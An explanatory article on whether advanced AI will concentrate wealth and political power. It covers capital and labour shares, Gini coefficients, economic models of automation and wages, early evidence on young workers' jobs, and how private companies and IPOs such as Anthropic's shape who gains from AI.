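# Will advanced AI concentrate wealth and power, or will markets and other counterweights limit it?

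## What is meant by concentrated wealth and power, and where do things stand?

Economists, political theorists and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands. Those who expect concentration argue that factory owners have needed workers, and governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even people with little property have been able to earn wages and withhold their support. Machines that can do the work would end that dependence. Others expect existing counterweights such as competition, elections and courts to keep working, or new ones to appear, for instance if capable AI becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use.

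In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel make the economic case that ownership will concentrate. Rose Hadshar makes the political case in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She also lists reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may turn out less capable than its developers hope, and voters, journalists and officials will fight to keep their influence.

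### The terms of the debate

Capital here means everything productive other than human work, including machines, chips, software, buildings and land. A country's income is divided between the people who work and the people who own capital. If a barber's shop has £100 left after paying for supplies, and £70 goes to the barbers as wages and £30 to the owners of the chairs and premises, the labour share is 70% and the capital share is 30%. The national shares are calculated the same way for the whole economy. Trammell puts the capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40% historically, so most income there has come from working.

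Full automation is a hypothetical state in which machines can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as people. Trammell allows that people might still have jobs under full automation, even very well paid ones. His argument depends on machines being able to make everything people value, or a close substitute, without human labour.

Forecasts of when AI could replace human workers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, the same researchers gave a 50% chance only by 2116. The survey predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so its dates deserve little weight now. But the 69-year gap between two descriptions of what sounds like the same event shows why it matters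 which one a forecaster means.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the program performs well. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with suitable machines can run them. Training and running a model both require compute, or computing capacity, which in practice comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Compute is expensive. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI and the most expensive known at the time.

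### The Gini coefficient

Economists often summarize a distribution with one number, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It equals the average income gap across all possible pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the average income.

Take four people who earn 10, 20, 30 and 40. Their average income is 25, and the average gap across all sixteen pairings is 12.5. Dividing 12.5 by 50 gives a Gini of 0.25. If one of the four earned the whole 100 and the others nothing, the average gap would be 37.5 and the Gini 0.75. (Four people are too few for the coefficient to reach 1; in a population of millions, a single owner of everything would bring it as close to 1 as makes no difference.)

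A large population would have a Gini of 0.75 if a quarter of the people split everything equally and the rest had nothing. At 0.9, a tenth of the people would split everything. Real distributions are never this simple, and quite different ones can have the same Gini, but these examples give a sense of scale.

The Gini coefficient does not measure how high incomes are. Halving the four incomes would make everyone poorer but leave the Gini at 0.25. If the incomes instead rose to 15, 25, 40 and 120, the Gini would rise to about 0.41, even though everyone would be richer.

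### Income, wealth, market power and political power

Income is what a household receives over a year, while wealth is what it owns at a given moment, minus its debts. A newly qualified surgeon with student loans may have a high income and negative wealth, and a retired farmer may have the reverse. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

The effect of unequal wealth on income inequality depends on the capital share. Suppose 1% of the population owned all of a country's machines, buildings and land. If the capital share were 30%, that group would collect 30% of national income on top of its members' wages. It would collect only 5% if the capital share were 5%, and income inequality would then depend mostly on how wages were distributed.

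Market power is a company's ability to set prices or terms without rivals undercutting it. A company can have a lot of it in one market and hardly affect the country as a whole. Trammell gives the example of carrots, where two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's supply. This adds very little to American income inequality because carrots account for such a small share of total income. He thinks concentrated ownership of capital in general would be more harmful, even if capital's share of income were low, because it would also bring political and military power.

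Political power is influence over laws, taxes and the use of force. Power is concentrated when a small group makes the important decisions and others cannot check it. 80,000 Hours is concerned with the extreme case, in which a handful of people could make all the important decisions about the future. It points out in its profile that no institution, including the most powerful government, comes near that today.

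Political power can become more concentrated while income becomes less so. Global income inequality is falling, according to 80,000 Hours, but democracy has declined over roughly the same period. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores each country from 0 to 1 on elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive, using the judgements of thousands of scholars and country experts gathered by the V-Dem Institute. The world's average score, weighted by population, has fallen 30% from its peak in 2003. Expert scores are weaker evidence than tax records, but a fall that large is hard to explain as noise.

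Checks on power can also weaken while elections continue largely unchanged. In the United States in 2025, Nord and colleagues' measure of how much Congress constrains the president fell by a third, while their electoral measures held steady.

### Income and wealth today

The latest U.S. income figures, which the Census Bureau released in September 2026, cover 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. household income reaches a record high, but gains were uneven* (2026) reports that a household at the 90th percentile, with more income than nine in ten others, received about 13 times as much as one at the 10th percentile. In 1967 the ratio was about nine to one. KSL's *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (2026) puts the two incomes at $261,300 and a little over $20,000, and the median at a record $87,460. These pre-tax figures include wages, investment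 income and cash benefits such as Social Security, but not food aid or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

Taxes and tax credits narrow the income gap but have not stopped it from growing. The ratio of top to bottom incomes after tax rose from 8.6 in 2009 to 9.9 in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* (2025).

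Trammell gives the American Gini for income before redistribution as 0.42, which looks low beside the Census figures. If the logarithms of household incomes followed a bell curve, a common rough assumption, a ratio of 13 between the 90th and 10th percentiles would correspond to a Gini of about 0.52. Actual incomes fit that curve only loosely, so 0.52 is only a guide, but the gap suggests that the 0.42 figure uses a different definition of income, perhaps one that already accounts for some taxes and benefits or adjusts for household size.

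Whether inequality appears to rise or fall can depend on how income is defined. The U.S. Census Bureau (2023) found that between 2021 and 2022 the pre-tax Gini fell by 1.2% while the post-tax Gini rose by 3.2%, probably because pandemic payments and enlarged tax credits ended. According to Trammell, the highest national income Gini on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

Wealth is more unequal than income. Trammell puts the American Gini for wealth at 0.75, but this figure is uncertain. His essay originally gave 0.83, from a 2023 UBS report that has since disappeared from the web, and he suspects that the higher number was a mistake. If one group split all the wealth equally and everyone else had none, that group would be a quarter of the population at a Gini of 0.75 and about a sixth at 0.83. Both estimates are well above any plausible Gini for income, and Trammell, following the French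 economist Thomas Piketty, says that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record.

Company shares are distributed even more unequally. As of 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock. Of the publicly traded shares that American households owned in 2023, the wealthiest 1% had 54%, the next 9% had 39%, the next 40% had 6%, and the bottom 50% had 1%. Trammell gets a Gini coefficient of 0.9 by treating everyone within each group as equal. He thinks the true figure is probably well over 0.9, because shares are probably divided very unequally within the wealthiest 1% too. The bottom 50% hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes.

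This pattern of ownership already affects incomes. *U.S. income data for 2024*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, reports that the top 10% received their highest share of American income since 2000. That group owns so much of the country's financial assets and private businesses that its share can rise even when other households' wages are rising.

The gap between the richest and poorest is much wider worldwide. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men were together worth around $1 trillion in 2025. Fortunes of that size consist largely of shares, so the total will have changed with the stock market since then.

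Trammell notes that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because they could import equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. This has tended to reduce inequality between countries.

No single country or company dominates the world economy. 80,000 Hours says that no country earns more than a quarter of world output, though this depends on how output is measured. At market exchange rates, the United States earns about a quarter. 80,000 Hours also says that no company earns as much as 1%, citing Walmart, the largest company by revenue, whose $680 billion is about 0.6% of a world output of $110 trillion. This comparison overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes money passed on to suppliers, while world output doesn't count the same goods twice. A company's revenue is also a poor guide to its political influence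 or its control over technology that others need.

### Political rights today

Nord and colleagues define an electoral democracy as a country with free, fair and recurring elections, votes for all adults, parties that can form and compete, elected officials who really govern, and enough freedom of speech, media and association to make the contest reasonably fair. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive, and a rule of law that protects civil liberties.

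At the end of 2025 they counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, though some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 2.2 billion people, or 26% of the world, lived in democracies (1.6 billion in electoral democracies and 0.6 billion in liberal ones). The other 6 billion lived in autocracies. The 80,000 Hours figure of "over two billion" people in electoral democracies is correct if it includes the liberal ones.

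In 2005 the world's population was split evenly between democracies and autocracies. A few large countries account for much of the change since then. Nord and colleagues class India, which has more than a billion people, as an electoral autocracy, and in 2025 they reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy.

### Three separate claims

The fear that AI will concentrate wealth and power contains three claims:

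- Ownership becomes more unequal, so that a smaller part of the population holds a larger part of the world's capital.
- Most people become poorer, in the plain sense that they can buy less than before. A smaller slice of a much larger total would not count.
- Most people lose political influence, so that they can no longer affect or check the decisions of those who govern, whether or not elections continue.

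Each can be true without the others. ConsumerAffairs reports that since 1967, US income after inflation has risen by about 56% at both the median and the 10th percentile, and by about 121% at the 90th. The gap widened a great deal while most households became better off. A large war can narrow the gap by destroying old fortunes, while leaving nearly everyone poorer. 80,000 Hours considers a future in which most people have no political say but live better than the richest people do now, if those in charge choose to allow it.

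An argument that AI will make ownership more unequal does not by itself show that most people will become poorer or lose political influence. They become poorer only if their wages fall and no other income makes up the loss. They lose political influence only if the owners can use their money to control government, or if governments no longer depend on anyone else.

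## How could AI move income from workers to owners?

Average wages have risen for about two centuries while machines have taken over one kind of work after another. Workers gained from machines they did not own, but advanced AI could change that.

### Why more machines have meant higher pay

Trammell uses hammers to explain why the rich have not been able to pull away from everyone else just by investing more. A carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer and very little from a third. Likewise, if owners keep adding machines while the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less to output than the one before, and the income from each machine falls. Meanwhile, each worker has more equipment and produces more per hour, so employers bid up wages.

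Owners as a group can even end up with less income than they started with. Suppose a few families own every oasis in a desert. Each family can earn more by digging another. If they all keep digging until water is abundant, its price falls by a larger factor than the quantity grows, so their combined income drops and most of the benefit goes to the people who drink the water.

A shortage of workers would not limit the usefulness of robots that could do whole jobs by themselves. The thousandth robot might be nearly as useful as the hundredth, and the share of income going to robot owners would keep growing as more robots were built.

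The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), shows which of these cases an economy is closer to. It is the percentage change in the amount of capital that producers use per worker, divided by the percentage change in wages relative to the cost of renting capital. In an example from the economist Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), wages rise by 10% relative to equipment costs and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2. Accumulating capital lowers the capital share when σ is below 1, as in the desert, and raises it when σ is above 1.

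### A worked example

A standard formula for a whole economy's output is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight capital has. The remaining number, ρ (rho), sets the elasticity, because σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is 0 the formula turns into Y = K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function.

If competition makes firms pay for each worker and each machine what the last one hired adds to output, capital's share of output is aK^ρ divided by the sum in the square brackets. The wage is the rest of output divided by the number of workers.

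Suppose a is 1/3 and labour stays at 1. With one unit of capital, output is 1, owners receive 33% of it and the wage is 0.67, whatever the elasticity. Now suppose capital grows from 1 to 10.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Capital share | Wage | Change in wage | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5% | 1.36 | +104% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 33% | 1.44 | +115% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 61% | 1.15 | +72% | 0.18 |

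In the first row, for example, σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1 and K^ρ = 1/10. The capital term in the brackets is then 0.033 and the labour term is 0.667, so capital's share is about 5% of the total.

Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. Wages rise in every row. In the last row, workers' share falls from 67% to 39%, but their pay rises by 72% because output nearly triples. In the first row, which repeats the desert example, owners have ten times as much capital but about a fifth of their original income.

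Real economies have accumulated far more than ten times their original capital, yet the capital share has not collapsed to 5%. The example leaves out new technology. Trammell points out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, so each hour of work produces more. If the number of machines grows tenfold and each worker also becomes ten times as productive, the balance between capital and labour stays the same, and so do their shares of income.

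### What elasticity have economists measured?

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejected an elasticity of exactly 1 throughout their analysis.

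The true figure may be lower still. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates, averaging 0.9, from 121 studies. Imprecise studies tended to report higher numbers, a sign that researchers and journals had favoured large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies with better methods lowered it to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that the last step depends on judgements about which methods are better, but none of their corrected figures comes near 1.

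Trammell also notes that among countries using the most advanced technology of their time, capital's share of income tends to be smaller in those with more capital per worker. He argues that if capital had not needed workers, growth would have sped up with each improvement in technology, because better machines would have built more machines. Growth in the leading economies has instead been roughly steady.

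Thomas Piketty, the best-known dissenter, thinks the elasticity has been above 1 for centuries. He points to Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when both had relatively little capital. If the elasticity were below 1, the capital share should have risen, but it fell. However, governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. Trammell also cites work by Matthew Rognlie in which the discrepancy disappears once housing is excluded and depreciation and prices are handled properly. Evidence from two countries over a few decades is also weak compared with thousands of estimates.

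All of these estimates describe equipment that needed people, so they are weak evidence about machines that could do a whole job unaided, though they are good evidence that accumulating capital has helped workers in the past. Albrecht, who criticises Trammell's conclusions, finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labour and raise capital's share of income, but he doubts that the share would reach 100%.

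### How automation can lower wages

The labour share has already declined worldwide. Gechert and colleagues note that if σ is below 1, cheaper and more plentiful machines should have raised the labour share, so something else must have pushed it down. Economists have suggested offshoring, slower productivity growth, demographic change, the growing dominance of large firms, and automation as causes.

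Automation here means that machines start doing tasks that only people could do before, which is different from adding more machines of the same kind. It can lower wages even when σ is well below 1.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show how AI could move income from workers to owners, building on earlier models by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide human work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or recognising the expression on a student's face, and rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, people can do every task, while machines at any given time can do only those that need less than a certain amount of computation. Output requires the whole range of tasks, and doing more of one does little to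 make up for a shortage of another.

Automating one more task both raises and lowers wages. Machines are plentiful, so more of that task gets done, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises pay. But the people who used to do the task have to compete for the tasks that are left, which lowers pay. The upward effect is stronger early on, but the downward effect outweighs it once few human tasks remain.

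One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten units of capital for every unit of labour, and σ is only 0.2. Their formulas give the following results, with the wage in an economy without machines set at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
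| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Workers' pay rises almost sevenfold through most of the automation process, then falls by about 85% as machines take over roughly the next tenth of the tasks. Someone who saw only the first four-fifths of the process would have no reason to expect the fall.

The fall ends when 91% of tasks are automated, because capital makes up ten of the eleven units available to do the work. At that point, each remaining human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital, so labour is no longer scarce. This threshold, K/(K+L), does not depend on the elasticity, so the low estimates of elasticity from past data do not rule out a collapse.

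More capital can reverse the fall in wages. If machines can still do only 91% of the tasks but their number rises from 10 to 100 units, the same formulas give a wage of about 20. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, though, no amount of extra capital raises wages in their model, because no task requires people.

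They simulate four versions of the race:

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and some always remain, wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century.
- If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise at first and then collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the simulations, notes that the collapse comes before full automation.
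- If that happens within five years, output grows even faster and the collapse comes sooner.
- If AI automates a large batch of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, wages collapse and later recover, once enough capital has built up.

The simulations show which assumptions lead to which outcome, but nobody has measured how the difficulty of human tasks is distributed, so it is unclear which assumptions are right.

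A common objection is that technology creates new jobs, such as digital media marketing, which didn't exist in 1950. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI model, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and trying again. A machine that can already do each of those steps can do the new job as soon as it appears. This reply is persuasive if machines can do nearly everything, but until then, new jobs may well draw on abilities that machines lack.

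### Would wages fall below today's?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo looks at what happens after AI can do all valuable work, given enough compute. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless more of it gets done. He thinks this likely includes producing energy, advancing science and feeding people. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary, and the economy can keep growing without more of it.

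AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of the economy as it grew. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. In both cases the price of compute limits the wage. If a machine needs $30 of compute to do what a person does in an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $30 an hour. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

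Workers' share of income might take a long time to shrink, because even if people knew how to automate all work, they might not have enough computers to do it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. However, the computer estimate dates from 2023 and capacity has grown quickly since, and an AI system might do a job with far fewer operations than a brain uses.

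Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Under that condition, some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce things the old way. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, they would already be doing so in a competitive market. Workers as a group therefore earn at least what they did before, although people with particular skills may earn less.

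This result doesn't contradict Korinek and Suh's 85% fall, because the two measure wage changes from different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages fall from a peak back to 1, their level without any machines. Restrepo's economy also starts without compute, and his model includes no other equipment. Workers' wages today depend partly on having factories, roads and farmland to work with. People in the AI-free zone would need those things too, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

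Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when other resources are scarce. He replies that total income from wages, land and similar resources would still rise, and that people own those resources just as they own their labour. But ownership of those resources is unequal, and someone who rents a flat and owns no shares receives only the wage.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* models wages when land is scarce, treating AGI systems as additional workers. It uses the formula Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital, W is land and the three exponents add up to 1. With illustrative exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wage falls by 60% if the number of workers, human and artificial, grows tenfold and nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage still falls by about 21%, because the amount of land is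 fixed. Technology would have to improve by about 26% to prevent that fall.

Better technology has more than made up for scarce land since the Industrial Revolution, and the essay says it could keep doing so for many years after AGI. But the essay is pessimistic about the long run, when inventions become harder to find and wages could fall to the cost of running an AI worker. For most of history, wages could not stay below the cost of feeding a person, because the workforce would shrink. Machines that need less energy than people would remove that limit.

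The essay puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within a century. It describes these figures as guesses, and they are not derived from the model. People could still live on investments, family or public support, so the figures are not estimates of the chance of mass starvation.

### Will the work left to people become more valuable?

Optimists about wages point to the tasks that AI would leave to people. Haircuts take about as long as they did a century ago, yet barbers earn far more, because barbershops have to compete for workers with employers whose workers have become more productive. This is the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. If AI makes most goods and services very cheap but cannot produce some important ones, people will spend a larger share of their money on those, and labour's share of income could rise. Trammell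 agrees that this would happen if labour remained a bottleneck.

The task model produces the same result, with wages rising almost sevenfold while machines take over the first 82% of tasks. So the disagreement is mainly about whether there will be anything important that machines can't do, and whether capital will grow fast enough if there is only a little.

Customers might still prefer people for some work. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society could reserve for people even if machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. Restrepo doubts that a preference for the human touch would last once machines were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked empathy. Perhaps they wouldn't, but a preference for human bartenders or musicians could last longer, because the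 human presence is much of what the customer pays for.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer concentrates on what it does best relative to the other things it could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from his deals.

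In the post's main example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by handling a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor can produce $200. But the same compute can produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor gets the work.

The example depends on the price of compute. The AI produces five times as much value as the doctor, so a fifth of that compute would replace an hour of her work. If the full amount costs $2,000, replacing her costs $400, and she is the cheaper option. If more data centres cut the price to $50, replacing her would cost $10, and she could not charge more than $10 an hour. Medicine would still be her best choice of job because she would keep her comparative advantage in it, but it might not pay enough to live on.

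Noahpinion answers that compute will never become cheap in this sense, because a richer society will always find more valuable things to do with it. Restrepo's model partly supports this, since the price of compute and the wage both settle above zero, however much compute there is. But the wage does not keep rising as society gets richer, so the post's $2,000 doctor's appointments would need another explanation, such as patients insisting on a human.

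Restrepo also explains why the two sides do not each specialise. In David Ricardo's example of trade, each of two countries makes one good. But when one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. An economy with vast amounts of compute would be like the larger country.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that everyone in Africa has a comparative advantage in something, yet about 20% of the continent's people are undernourished and about a billion cannot afford a healthy diet.

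Noahpinion expects good jobs to last only if something limits AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips or laws restricting data centres. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed when cars arrived because the land and human care they needed had more profitable uses. The post concedes that the same could happen to people if AI owners bid up the price of energy and land. The argument is sound if AI is limited in this way, but its conclusion depends mostly on that limit.

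### What has happened to jobs so far?

The best-known evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Within each age group, they compared employment in occupations whose tasks AI can do with employment in less exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

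A 19% gap measures employment in exposed occupations relative to the others, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. It would appear, for example, if employment fell by 11% in exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the others. It can also appear without layoffs if firms hire fewer beginners.

The pattern fits the idea that AI can already do much of what a junior programmer or customer service worker does, but less of what people learn on the job. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called this diagnosis flawed when the study reported a smaller gap of 16%. It is hard to isolate AI's effect because the jobs most exposed to it have other things in common, such as that people can do them from home.

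Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined that possibility using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared changes in early-career hiring across more and less exposed occupations, regions and firms. On its own, exposure to AI predicted a fall in openings for beginners. When they analysed AI and remote work together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

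The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Remote work is a plausible cause, because beginners learn by watching and asking colleagues, and firms may find them harder to train when staff are at home. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than others, but found no consistent negative effect of AI exposure on pay.

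These studies make it hard to attribute the whole 19% to AI, and AI is very unlikely to have caused the decline in early 2022. The studies are less convincing about what has happened since then. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, before most of the past year's rapid gains in AI, while the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026. Remote work spread mainly during the pandemic, so it could explain a gap that keeps growing only if its effects were long delayed.

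Remote work and AI may also act together, because a job that people can do entirely on a screen, with written instructions and digital files, is easier to hand to an AI system. When the same occupations score high on both remote work and AI exposure, the two effects are hard to separate statistically. Records of which firms use AI, and for which tasks, would separate them better than scores for what AI could do in principle. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for this kind of data.

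Even if AI clearly affected young workers' jobs, its effect on owners' income would still be uncertain. A firm that hires fewer graduates may pay its experienced staff more because AI makes them more productive, so its total wage bill may hardly change. It may also pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. The labour share was falling before the current AI models existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Healthy employment figures today, however, are a poor guide to what would happen close to full automation. In Korinek and Suh's example of the task model, wages are still near their peak when machines can do four-fifths of the work.

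## If owners receive most income, does inequality keep growing?

A larger capital share makes owners richer relative to workers, but it does not by itself make one owner's fortune grow faster than another's. Trammell and Patel argue in their December 2025 essay that under full automation the gaps between fortunes would keep growing, and that nothing in the economy itself would stop this. They take the mechanism from Piketty. They think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, but is probably right about a future in which it does neither.

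### How fortunes would pull apart

When nearly all income comes from capital, people's incomes depend on how much capital they own. If every American's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that held all the country's capital, the income Gini would then rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the Gini for wealth. Trammell expects it to go higher, because companies would gain the most from automation and the Gini for company shares is probably above 0.9. He uses 0.95 as an illustration.

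Inequality would then stay at that level if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. But the rich have tended to save a larger share of their income, and large fortunes can earn higher returns because their owners can pay for better managers and choose from a wider range of investments. Piketty found that among America's largest university endowments, larger funds earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010.

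Suppose two families each start with £1 million. One earns 10% a year and saves 80% of that income, so its fortune grows by 8% a year. The other earns 8% and saves 40%, so its fortune grows by 3.2%. After 50 years they have £46.9 million and £4.8 million, a gap of almost ten to one. After a century the gap is about 94 to one.

Most of the gap comes from saving. If both families earned a 10% return and only their saving differed, the gap after 50 years would be 6.6 to one. If both saved 80% and only their returns differed, the gap would be 2.1 to one.

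The family that falls behind still becomes almost five times richer. It also spends more than the thriftier family for about the first 19 years, starting at £48,000 a year compared with £20,000. A family that starts with no wealth and has no wage to save from never builds any.

In an economy that needs workers, falling returns and rising wages would keep the gap from growing like this. If the return fell from 10% to 4%, the thriftier family's fortune would grow by only 3.2% a year, and families without capital would earn more from their work.

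New companies have also changed who is rich. Small, young firms produce much of each year's growth, largely by taking customers from established firms. Part of the gain goes to founders and early employees who were not already rich. If AI systems do the founders' work, that part goes to the systems' owners instead.

Wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up fortunes too. Trammell thinks that AI might help make the world more stable and that families will find better ways to stop their heirs from spending the capital. Family trusts already do this to some extent. Heirs who did spend everything could hardly recover, because they would have no wages to rebuild with. American charitable foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20% would still grow by 15%.

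How much risk people took would also affect who ended up richest. For example, if a bet pays back double the stake 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, someone who stakes a fifth of their wealth each time typically gains about 2% per bet. Someone who stakes half typically loses about 3% per bet because losses compound, even though the average outcome is a gain. The Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that maximises long-run growth, gives one fifth here. Trammell notes that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who roughly followed this rule would eventually own almost everything.

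He does not try to explain why the rich save more, because his argument requires only that some people keep saving more than others. But that is a strong assumption over several generations. If thrifty parents often had extravagant children, the gap would still tend to widen, but much more slowly, because the saving of some generations would be partly offset by the spending of others.

### Who can buy the best investments?

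Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, so most people cannot buy their shares. Trammell calls the shift towards such companies the privatisation of returns. He calculates from Federal Reserve data that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. The figure excludes financial companies and includes long-established family businesses as well as start-ups, so it is only a rough guide to how much growth the public is missing.

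The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology and less in its equipment. Outsiders find technology hard to value, and publishing the details can help competitors. Large investors can pay experts to examine a company in private, but small investors cannot, so they offer less for its shares. Trammell expects companies to have even less incentive to list on a stock exchange as wealth becomes more concentrated, because the public would have little money to invest.

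Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a recent test. Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025 and about $350 billion that December, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). By May 2026 it was valued at $965 billion, according to NerdWallet's *What to Know Ahead of Anthropic's IPO*. Some of this fivefold rise was new money from investors, so early investors gained less than the valuations suggest. Ordinary savers also had a small indirect stake through listed companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had invested in Anthropic or agreed to.

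Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company planned to reserve up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, compared with the 5 to 10% typical of large American listings. Even the full 20% would be worth only $16 billion, or about 1% of the company.

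Access also depended on where people lived. The offering was open to individuals in the United States, Japan, Britain and a dozen other countries, but not India, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. Indians could still buy shares once trading began, but the price had risen by then. The first trades were at $111.50, compared with $83 in the offering, and the shares ended the day at $97.17.

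Private access to shares is not always an advantage. Joel Shulman, who runs an investment firm, told Kiplinger's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) that sellers had offered him Anthropic shares over the summer at valuations well above $2 trillion. Anyone who accepted paid more than the public did in November. He also worried that insiders, some of whom could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, would pass their risk on to people saving for retirement.

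Kiplinger also reports that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX raised nearly $86 billion from its own listing in June 2026. Two of the most valuable private companies went public within six months, which suggests that companies with very high costs still want money from public investors. But both listed after much of their growth, and over a third fewer American companies completed a listing in 2026 than in 2025.

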